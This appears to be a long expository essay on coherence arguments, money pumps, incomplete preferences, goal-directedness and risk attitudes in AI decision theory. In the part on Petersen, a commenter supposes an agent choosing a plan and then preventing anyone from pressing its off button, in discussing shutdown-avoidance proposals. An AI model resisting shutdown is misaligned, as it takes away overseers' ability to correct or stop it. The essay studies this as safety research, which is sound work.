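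An agent with foresight wouldn't pay the first penny, because it would know that it would later change its mind. Gustafsson has a money pump for this agent too. Suppose the switch starts on the gamble for $5 million, and the agent knows that if the coin lands tails, someone will offer to move it to the guaranteed million for free. The agent would accept, so before the toss it faces a 50% chance of $1 million, which it likes less than a 45% chance of $5 million. It will therefore pay a penny in advance to lock the switch, although it could have kept the 45% chance for free by turning down the later offer.

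An agent could avoid being exploited by planning to turn down the offer and then doing so, even though it would prefer to accept when the time came. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) uses it to argue that agents can violate independence without being exploitable. The essay relies on a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that independence follows if agents carry out their plans and base each choice only on what is still possible. An agent that carries out its plans but lets possibilities that are no longer open affect its choices can therefore violate independence without being exploitable.

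The essay also describes agents as immune to money pumps if they predict their own changes of mind and plan around them. That seems wrong, because the agent that pays for the lock predicts and plans in this way. Even by the essay's own account, such agents may settle for a plan that was dominated from the start.

Gustafsson has two main replies to resolute choice. If the agent still prefers to accept the offer when it arrives, turning it down means acting against its own preferences, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, the agent avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences that exposed it. A defender of resolute choice could answer that the agent's preferences were about whole plans all along, so it never has to override or change them. Gustafsson's replies are also weaker against predictions about how agents will behave than against claims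 about rationality, because an engineer could build a machine that sticks to its plans whether or not philosophers consider this rational.

Researchers are still developing new money pumps. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) targets agents that care whether they know the odds. For example, an ambiguity-averse agent might prefer to bet on a colour when it knows what share of the balls in an urn are that colour, however the bet is framed. The argument makes only minimal assumptions about the agent, and it doesn't require rational agents to expect that they will choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

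### The axiom without a money pump

No one has found a true money pump for continuity. The agent that accepts no extra risk of death for any amount of money will pay a penny to avoid any risk of death, however small. Gustafsson calls the argument against such an agent "almost a money-pump argument", because an exploiter can collect a fixed payment while being almost certain to give nothing in return.

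But this isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent is paying for a reduction in risk that it values more than a penny. Bales adds that such agents may be hard to exploit in practice. If a swindler offers an infinite benefit for £100, an agent that cares about infinite benefits still has to consider whether the swindler is lying and whether there is a better way to pursue such benefits with the £100.

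### What the complete class theorem proves

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument that agents should multiply utilities by probabilities is the complete class theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald. The theorem is about policies for choosing actions based on observations. One policy dominates another if it does better in some possible circumstances and worse in none. Roughly, the theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a non-zero probability.

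Suppose the courier can't observe the crossing before leaving and has no opinion about how likely it is to be open. There is also now a Route C:

| | Crossing open | Crossing shut |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Route B | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Route C | 27 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Coin toss between A and B | 25 minutes on average | 45 minutes on average |

Neither route A nor route B is better than route C in both circumstances, but the coin toss is. Route C is also never the best choice for a courier who minimises expected time, because it beats route A only if the chance of an open crossing is above about 0.87 and beats route B only if that chance is below about 0.59. Routes A and B are each best for some values of that chance, so a courier who avoids dominated policies acts as if they had assigned a probability to the crossing being open.

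This is a substantial result, because we get probabilities without assuming that the courier has any. But we started with a complete ranking of results. In the example, we assumed that only minutes matter and that it makes sense to average them over a coin toss. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent with preferential gaps, so we can't use it to show that such an agent will follow dominated policies.

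Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator starts from a similar assumption, that the administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. Buying a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life, but not a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, would waste money that could save more people. Roughly speaking, if no reallocation of the money would save more lives, the administrator's choices fit a single price per life, such as $500,000. This follows because every option is already measured in lives. If the administrator also cares about something they can't compare with lives, this argument can't be used to put a price on it.

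### Thornley's criticism

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose 2023 criticism Bales discusses, argues that no theorem establishes the first step of the argument from exploitation. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms with utility functions and do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch books apply only to beliefs, as does Cox's theorem, which gives conditions under which degrees of belief behave like probabilities. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley also thinks Omohundro's derivation fails because it overlooks completeness and continuity.

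That leaves the money-pump arguments, which depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose over time. Thornley focuses on the one for completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be an expected-utility maximiser, and Gustafsson also assumes completeness in his arguments for full transitivity, continuity, and the version of independence that the theorem needs.

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. It may choose arbitrarily, either because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Slightly improving one of the options shows which is the case. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But if someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still has none when $1 is added to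 the egg, they have a preferential gap. Making one option slightly worse also works as a test.

The simplest pump for completeness exploits this insensitivity. Let $A$ be the egg, $A^-$ the egg with $1 less, and $B$ the album. The agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but has a gap between each of them and $B$. It starts with the egg and makes two choices:

- Keep $A$, or swap it for $B$ and go on to the next choice.
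- Keep $B$, or swap it for $A^-$.

The agent might make both swaps, because each time it doesn't prefer what it has to what it would get. It would then have the egg but $1 less, when it could have kept the egg for free.

But the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up $A$, this policy rules out $A^-$, so the agent keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred $A^-$ to $B$.

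Thornley argues that this policy never forces an agent to take an option it likes less than another available one, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can use backward induction. Such an agent gives up $A$ only if at least one of the options ahead is no worse than $A$. Suppose the policy later ruled out $B$ because it is worse than $A$, and the only alternative, $C$, were worse than $B$. By transitivity, $C$ would also be worse than $A$. Every option ahead would then have been worse than $A$, so the agent wouldn't have given $A$ up.

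### Should options that are gone affect a choice?

Gustafsson had already considered ways to avoid this loss that depend on the agent's earlier choices. He argues that once the agent has the album, the original egg is a sunk cost, and the agent should compare only the album and the egg with $1 less. He thinks the agent's mistake is giving up the egg, because an agent should avoid a choice that might leave it with a worse version of what it already has and can't lead to anything it prefers.

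He then builds a pump for agents that take this precaution. Suppose the agent has the egg and gets the following offers in order. Trading ends as soon as it accepts one.

| Offer | Result of accepting | What the agent expects if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 to keep the egg | Egg, $1 poorer | Egg, $2 poorer, or the album |
| Pay $2 to keep the egg | Egg, $2 poorer | Album |
| Swap the egg for the album | Album | Egg, or the album and $1 less |
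| Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Album, $1 poorer | Egg |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. At the last offer, the agent might either accept or refuse. It would therefore accept the free swap before that, to avoid the risk of getting the album with $1 less. Given a choice between paying $2 and getting the album, it might again do either. So it pays $1 at the start to avoid the risk of paying $2 later. It could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

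This pump forces a loss only on an agent that ignores the options it has turned down. An agent with Thornley's policy wouldn't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and it wouldn't take the album with $1 less after refusing the album for free. So if it refuses to pay at the start, it will end up with the egg or the album. Neither is worse than the egg with $1 less, so the agent has no reason to pay.

The dispute is therefore mainly about decision-tree separability. Gustafsson's argument about sunk costs has some force as a claim about rationality, since it is odd for an agent to refuse something because of an option that no longer exists. Separability is a much weaker basis for predicting what capable agents will do, because the policy needs only a record of what the agent has turned down, and the agent gives up nothing it cares about by following it. Bales nonetheless suspects that the money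 pump for completeness succeeds for modelling AI behaviour, although he doesn't defend this in detail.

### Petersen's formal result

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises the case for agents with preferential gaps. It responds to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who compare an agent with gaps to a committee and argue that it will play dominated strategies. Petersen proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given what is still available, then rules out any that were worse than another of these plans at an earlier point.

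Petersen distinguishes between losses that an agent's preferences force on it and losses that they merely permit, like the one in the simple tree with the egg and the album. An agent that follows the rule avoids both, as long as its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. This holds even when chance affects the results. It also holds whether the agent uses backward induction or picks an acceptable plan at each step, though the latter requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen shows that a simpler rule, without the comparison with earlier points, can permit a dominated plan even when the agent uses backward induction.

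The rule can make an agent look as if it has more preferences than it does. After swapping the egg for the album, the agent will always refuse the egg with $1 less, so an observer might conclude that it prefers the album. Thornley's proposal for building AI systems that don't resist being shut down relies on preferential gaps, so it would fail if following the rule gradually filled them all in.

Petersen argues that the gaps in an agent's preferences don't effectively close when the agent knows which choices are coming, because it was free to pick any of several plans at the start. If unexpected options appear, some gaps may effectively close, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. Suppose no amount of money would settle the choice between an egg and an album. Then all offers of an egg plus money form one group whose members can be compared with each other, and all offers of an album plus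 money form another. The choice between the best offer in each group always remains open.

A commenter on Petersen's article objects that the gaps in the agent's preferences close at the beginning, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Such an agent could pick a plan in which nobody presses its off button and then actively prevent anyone from pressing it. The objection seems right about what an observer would see in a single run, which is what matters for safety. But it doesn't show that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid exploitation, because an agent that could equally well have chosen the other plan has no single utility function that it had to follow.

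### Is "coherence theorem" a fair name?

Some of Thornley's critics reject his claim that there are no coherence theorems. They point out that all theorems have conditions, and that people often leave some out when describing a theorem in ordinary language. They also say that others had already objected to the assumption that an agent has preferences about everything.

They offer a simple theorem as an example. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move between any two situations, and the price is negative if it would need compensation. Suppose also that nobody can profit by leading it round in a circle. If the agent would pay to move from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $Z$, it must demand compensation to move from $Z$ to $X$. Otherwise, someone could profit by leading it from $X$ to $Y$ to $Z$ and back to $X$.

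This is a theorem about avoiding losses, but it assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move, and it shows only that the agent's preferences don't form a cycle. Thornley uses "coherence theorem" for something stronger, a proof that any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. The two sides agree about the mathematics, so their disagreement over the name matters less than whether people who use it mention the completeness assumption. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist, not proofs.

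### Would competition remove exploitable agents?

Even if there were a money pump for violating each axiom, we would need a reason to expect capable agents to avoid money pumps. The usual reason is competitive selection. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, keep the ones that perform well and abandon the rest, and may use AI to improve later systems. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this process should tend to remove those preferences.

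Bales doubts that competition would remove all violations of the axioms. Company boards face strong competition, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer $X$ to $Y$, Bob and Carol prefer $Y$ to $Z$, and Carol and Alice prefer $Z$ to $X$, the board has cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are transitive. Presumably the danger is small in practice, or voting has benefits that outweigh it. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because more intelligent creatures have more complicated preferences. He treats both points as suggestive, not decisive.

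His stronger argument is that removing every exploitable preference may not be worth the effort. Such a preference does harm only if someone exploits it, or if events happen to produce the same sequence of choices. An exploiter has to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it and have the right things to trade. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation, and an agent that satisfies all of them is still vulnerable to fraud, threats and people who know more about the stock market. Developers might do better to teach a system about finance than to remove every inconsistency from its preferences.

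An AI system may also lose out when it designs its own successor. Suppose a system prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. To give its successor transitive preferences, it has to drop or reverse one of these. If the successor prefers $A$ to $C$, it will sometimes use resources to get $A$ instead of $C$, even though the original system prefers $C$ to $A$.

None of this affects Gustafsson's argument, because he holds that an agent's rationality can't depend on which situations it happens to meet. On his view, a money pump that never occurs in practice still counts against the agent's preferences. That may be a reasonable view of rationality, but competition can only select against losses that actually occur.

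Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, keeps expected-utility maximisation as a modelling assumption while doubting this justification for it. He mentions the argument that optimisation will eliminate agents that suffer sure losses, and says he is sceptical of it, citing Thornley and Bales. Bales likewise thinks it can be reasonable to assume continuity for the sake of a simple model, as long as researchers remember that they have assumed it. (He also objects that a utility function can be made to fit any behaviour, so the conclusion would predict nothing without further assumptions about what agents want.)

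Yudkowsky's conclusion is more cautious than the three-step argument. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but expects a powerful AI to look coherent to humans if they can't see it defeating its own aims. Bales accepts a similar but weaker claim, that selection will push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that arise often and in which others could exploit them. An AI system that trades the same goods every day would probably learn to trade them at consistent rates. It would be under much less pressure to settle a choice it never faces, or one where keeping a record of past offers is enough to prevent a loss.

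## Does the description rule any behaviour out?

The prediction that capable agents will behave like expected-utility maximisers is informative only if an agent could behave otherwise. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour fits this description.

Suppose we know an agent's whole policy $\pi$, so we know which action it would take after any history $h$. We can then define a utility for each step:

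$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent gets one point at every step by following its policy and loses a point whenever it departs from that policy, so it maximises the total whatever the policy is.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If each second of twitching scores one point and each second of keeping still scores none, the robot always gets the highest possible score, so it is a perfect maximiser. There is also no obvious way to exploit it, since it keeps twitching whatever anyone offers. The same is true of an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

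*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a similar result for every Markov decision process, including for policies that choose at random. The reward is 0 for any action the policy might take and −1 for any other. This is consistent with the dispatcher's problem, because there a single reward had to favour two policies at once.

### Why the axioms allow this

Shah's construction works because the outcomes include the agent's own acts. If the outcomes are just cities and sums of money, the traveller who pays $3 to go from San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose and back has cyclic preferences, and no utility function fits them. But when the outcomes are complete histories, "in San Francisco after three rides" is a different outcome from "in San Francisco after refusing every ride". A utility function can then rank the first one higher, so the traveller's choices fit a preference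 for buying a round trip.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent when the same outcomes appear in different lotteries. If each outcome is described so finely that it can occur in only one situation, no two observed choices can conflict. Defenders of expected utility also redescribe outcomes to deal with Allais's choice problems. Shah adds that if the world is deterministic, we never see the agent choose between lotteries, so transitivity is the only axiom left to test. We can always satisfy it by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't.

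The theorem is still true, but finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour isn't evidence that the agent has goals in the ordinary sense. Shah is criticising the argument that very capable AI systems will have no visible inconsistencies and will therefore pursue goals dangerously. Part of that argument is that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. Shah replies that this depends on the kind of function. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, wrongly giving a 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe does little harm.

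Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. He also expects an agent that explicitly represents a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. But these expectations rest on facts about how people build machines, which the axioms don't supply.

### One behaviour, many goals

Even if we assume that an agent has a goal, we may not be able to infer which one from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed this problem in 2000 for agents that plan perfectly. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything an agent does.

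Other ambiguities are less trivial, like the two objectives that led to the same rule for the cart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies every change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policies the same. Watching the agent in several tasks can narrow down the possible reward functions. Any remaining ambiguity may be harmless. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, if we need the reward function only to compute an optimal policy, any function with the same optimal policies will do.

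The problem is worse if the agent may plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns reward functions into policies. We observe only the policy $p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for every policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

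Suppose a courier takes route A, which averages 30 minutes, instead of route B, which averages 28. The courier might be a perfect planner who wants a slow trip, or might want a fast trip and always choose the worse option for that goal. Changing the odds that the crossing on route B is open doesn't show which explanation is right. If the chance falls to 0.5, route B averages 40 minutes, and either kind of courier would switch to it. In general, reversing both the goal and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. If the planner is known to be perfect, however, observing enough different environments can determine the reward function up to its zero point and scale.

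We might hope to solve this by choosing the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Three absurd pairs are easy to write down once we know the policy:

- An agent that values nothing, with a planner that always outputs the policy.
- An agent with Shah's utility function, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
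- An agent with the negative of Shah's function, and a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward.

We can compute the policy from any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit it.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to separate the person's preferences from their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, but they prove that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, since reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the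 program's length.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they couldn't have learned these from observation alone. That seems right, though quite weak assumptions may rule out a lot. If we assume only that the courier doesn't systematically choose the worse option, we can rule out the explanation that the courier wants a fast trip but always picks the slower route.

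### Restricting the objective

Kalman's question about control rules had informative answers because he allowed only certain cost functions. A similar restriction for the twitching robot is to let utility depend only on the state of the world. If a twitch leaves that state unchanged, twitching has the same utility as staying still, so the robot maximises utility only in the sense that nothing it does changes the utility.

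This restriction also excludes some behaviour. Suppose a robot can move to the kitchen or the hall from either the bedroom or the study. It always goes to the kitchen from the bedroom and to the hall from the study. If the reward depends only on which room the robot is in, going to the kitchen is strictly best only if being there is worth more than being in the hall, and going to the hall is strictly best only if the reverse is true. The policy can be optimal if the two rooms are worth the same, but then the opposite choices are optimal too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows more generally that, if the reward depends only on states, some sets of policies can't be the set of optimal policies for any reward function, because they imply incoherent preferences over states.

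Restricting utility to snapshots of the world can exclude too much, though. A courier who has promised to take a particular route cares about the route as well as the arrival. Shah likewise sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility depends only on such snapshots. So the claim that an agent maximises some function of a particular list of things may be false.

Another approach counts something as an agent only if describing it as one is shorter than describing its mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes the physical stance, in which we predict a system from its physical make-up, from the intentional stance, in which we predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this distinction into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They start with equal probabilities for "agent" and "device", then update on what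 the system does.

They illustrate the idea with three examples. If we describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are a better description. A mechanical description of the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

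Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle has one of four goals, which takes two bits to specify. Described as a device, it has a rule that picks one of four moves in each of 24 situations, defined by its last move and what is in front of it. Specifying these rules takes 48 bits. The method classed some paths as those of an agent and others as those of a device.

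Favouring simpler descriptions works here because Orseau and colleagues fix the planner. Their agents choose the best move except for random errors, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. Whether something is classed as an agent still depends on how the observer measures simplicity. Orseau and colleagues warn that in one version of their method everything may look like an agent, because the ability to plan adds nothing to the length of an agent's description. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal's description twice.

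### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

For Dennett, we treat something as an agent in order to predict what it will do. Shah's utility function is useless for this, because we can't write down its value in a new situation until we know what the agent would do there. Knowing that a courier wants to meet a deadline, on the other hand, lets us predict how the courier will react to a new road closure.

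A description can be useful in this way without being the only one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats goals and beliefs as part of a perspective that an observer may adopt, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are usually many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. These interpretations may lead to different predictions about new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent might do in an environment where nobody has observed it.

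MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. They compare the agent with an imperfect maximiser that favours better actions more strongly as a parameter $\beta$ rises. For a single decision among $k$ actions, the score is

$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]}$$

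The score is how much better the imperfect maximiser predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting $\beta$ is $\log 2$, at which the maximiser also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is then −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because $\beta$ can be negative.

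In a small grid world, the score fell towards zero as MacDermott and colleagues made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. But when they had the method search for a utility function, the score stayed high as the target grew, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal predicted its moves well.

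To calculate a score, the researcher has to choose which variables the goal may concern. If the variable is something twitching can't affect, such as the temperature outside, the twitching robot scores 0. If the variable is the robot's own movements, ten seconds of twitching get the highest possible score, $10 \log 2$, or about 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and suggest leaving actions out of the variables or penalising complicated utility functions. A low score may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variables.

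Rajcic and Søgaard object that measures like this one assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one that moves away from it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To find out which, we need a model of what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They also discuss a later measure by Tom Everitt and colleagues that separates willingness from ability. It tests what an agent can do and then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

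Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent's false beliefs can also mislead an observer. An agent with a wrong map may fail to reach its goal even though it acts correctly according to the map.

### What an agent must know to keep succeeding

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the air conditioner stays on. The description "It keeps the room near the target temperature" fits the thermostat when it is connected to a heater, but not when it is connected to an air conditioner. "It turns its output on when the temperature is low" is accurate in both cases.

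An agent that succeeded despite such changes would have to keep track of what its actions do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind. If an agent knows which intervention on its environment is in force, and always chooses nearly as well as possible under many different interventions, we can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. For small losses, the model's error grows in proportion to the largest loss the agent incurs. If the agent always chooses optimally, the model is exact, except in rare environments where effects cancel out perfectly.

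The method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose we want to know how often rain leaves the crossing open. We arrange for it to rain with probability $q$, and otherwise have a railway worker hold the crossing open. The courier knows $q$ but can't see the weather. Suppose the courier takes route B when $q$ is below 0.5 and route A when it is above. A courier who minimises expected minutes is indifferent when the chance of an open crossing is 0.75. If $a$ is the chance that the crossing is open when it rains, then

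$$0.5a + 0.5 = 0.75$$

so $a = 0.5$. The courier's choices reveal this even if nobody has ever asked the courier about rain.

But this works only because we already know the goal, which the theorem also requires. A courier who minimises squared minutes is indifferent at about 0.84 instead of 0.75, and the same behaviour would then imply that $a$ is about 0.69. Levine notes that we can't recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't change the environment, so it doesn't apply directly to most tasks with several steps.

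Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover tasks with several steps. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching a series of states in order, and its success rate must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible rate for every goal with up to $n$ steps. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

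$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To get such an estimate, the observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which it pursues. For example, a courier might choose between finding the crossing open on more than 75 of the next 100 trips and finding it open on 75 or fewer. The choice is evidence about which is more likely, and repeating it with numbers other than 75 narrows the estimate. If the true probability is 0.8, $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the agent may fail to achieve most of its goals, but the error is still at most 0.18, and this bound shrinks as the goals get longer.

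Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't extend to every successful agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about the next step even if its policy reveals nothing about these probabilities. The pump that multiplies the water level by −0.618 doesn't need a model either, because it has only one goal in one unchanging tank. An agent that handles new goals may know less than one that handles changed environments. For example, the first agent may know that rain and a shut crossing go together without knowing which causes the other. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole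 state and doesn't act randomly, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these cases.

These results differ from Savage's theorem, which finds beliefs and a utility function that fit an agent's preferences. As Richens and colleagues point out, we may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random, although it needn't have learned anything. Their own theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at goals somebody else has chosen, and a robot that only twitches would fail at nearly all of these. The theorem establishes that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the conditions, and we could extract a world model from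 it even though looking up an action involves no prediction.

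## Is averaging over outcomes the right way to treat risk?

Expected utility theory rules out a kind of caution that many people find sensible, but only if we fix what counts as an outcome, for example sums of money. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can find a utility function that fits any behaviour.

### How much caution a utility function can express

An expected-utility maximiser can be cautious. The courier who minimises squared minutes takes route A, although route B is faster on average, because squaring gives a very late arrival so much weight.

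The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 20% chance of paying £1,000 and an 80% chance of paying nothing, which pays £200 on average. Suppose someone's utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.8, less than the utility of £100, so this person would rather have £100 for certain. Economists usually explain caution this way, with a curved utility function on which each extra pound adds less utility than the one before.

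The textbook's objection is that this conflates how much a person values each extra pound with how they feel about risk. A person might value every pound equally and still dislike gambling, or might get less from each extra pound but love the thrill. In the standard theory, though, only the shape of the utility curve can represent caution. Given an agent's utilities, only their average matters, so a coin toss between utilities of 0 and 2 has to be exactly as good as a guaranteed 1, and so does a coin toss between −100 and 102.

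One defence of averaging is that it does well in the long run. If you keep paying 40p for a bet that pays £1 when a fair coin lands heads, you will almost certainly gain about 10p per toss. But this depends on being able to keep playing. Suppose a startup has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pays nothing. An investor who receives a fresh £100,000 each year for ten years, and puts each sum into a different such startup, has about an 89% chance of ending up with at least £1 million. An investor who stakes everything each time will go bankrupt unless all ten startups succeed, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. A curved utility function can explain why nobody should stake everything each time. However, the long-run argument gives little support to averaging when a choice comes only once.

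### Allais's choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a problem that no curve can explain. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets, and you choose between A and B, then separately between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

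Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a million and B might leave them with nothing. They also prefer D to C, because both will probably pay nothing and D offers the larger prize.

Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then

$$u_1 > 0.01u_0 + 0.10u_5 + 0.89u_1, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11u_1 > 0.01u_0 + 0.10u_5$$

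If D has a higher expected utility than C, then

$$0.90u_0 + 0.10u_5 > 0.11u_1 + 0.89u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.01u_0 + 0.10u_5 > 0.11u_1$$

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. The two choices differ only in the last column, where A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D. The independence axiom implies that a result both options share shouldn't affect which is better.

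Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses to common preferences that seem to conflict with expected utility. We can give up the theory, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently so that the preferences fit it.

### Weighting the chance of doing better

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak replaces expected utility with an alternative, which she introduces through a choice between a stable job, with a utility of 4, and a start-up. The start-up has a utility of 1 if it fails (probability 0.2), 4 if it does moderately well (0.5), 6 if it does very well (0.29) and 7 if it is an amazing success (0.01). Its expected utility is 4.01, so someone who maximises expected utility joins the start-up.

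We can get the same average by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. The start-up guarantees at least 1. It has a 0.8 chance of adding 3 to that, a 0.3 chance of adding another 2 and a 0.01 chance of adding another 1:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 1 = 4.01$$

Buchak's rule applies a risk function $r$ to each of these probabilities first. For outcomes $x_1$ to $x_n$, ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

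$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big)$$

where $r(0) = 0$, $r(1) = 1$ and $r$ never falls as the probability rises. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, improvements that aren't guaranteed count for less, and the start-up is worth only 3.10. If $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$, it is worth 4.88. Two people can therefore agree about every utility and probability and still rationally choose different jobs.

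With $r(p) = p^2$ and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the rule fits the common pattern in Allais's problem:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1^2 \times 1$ | 1 |
| B | $0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.1^2 \times 1$ | 0.9901 |
| C | $0.11^2 \times 1$ | 0.0121 |
| D | $0.1^2 \times 2$ | 0.02 |

An ordinary maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D, since B averages 1.09 and D averages 0.2, against 0.11 for C.

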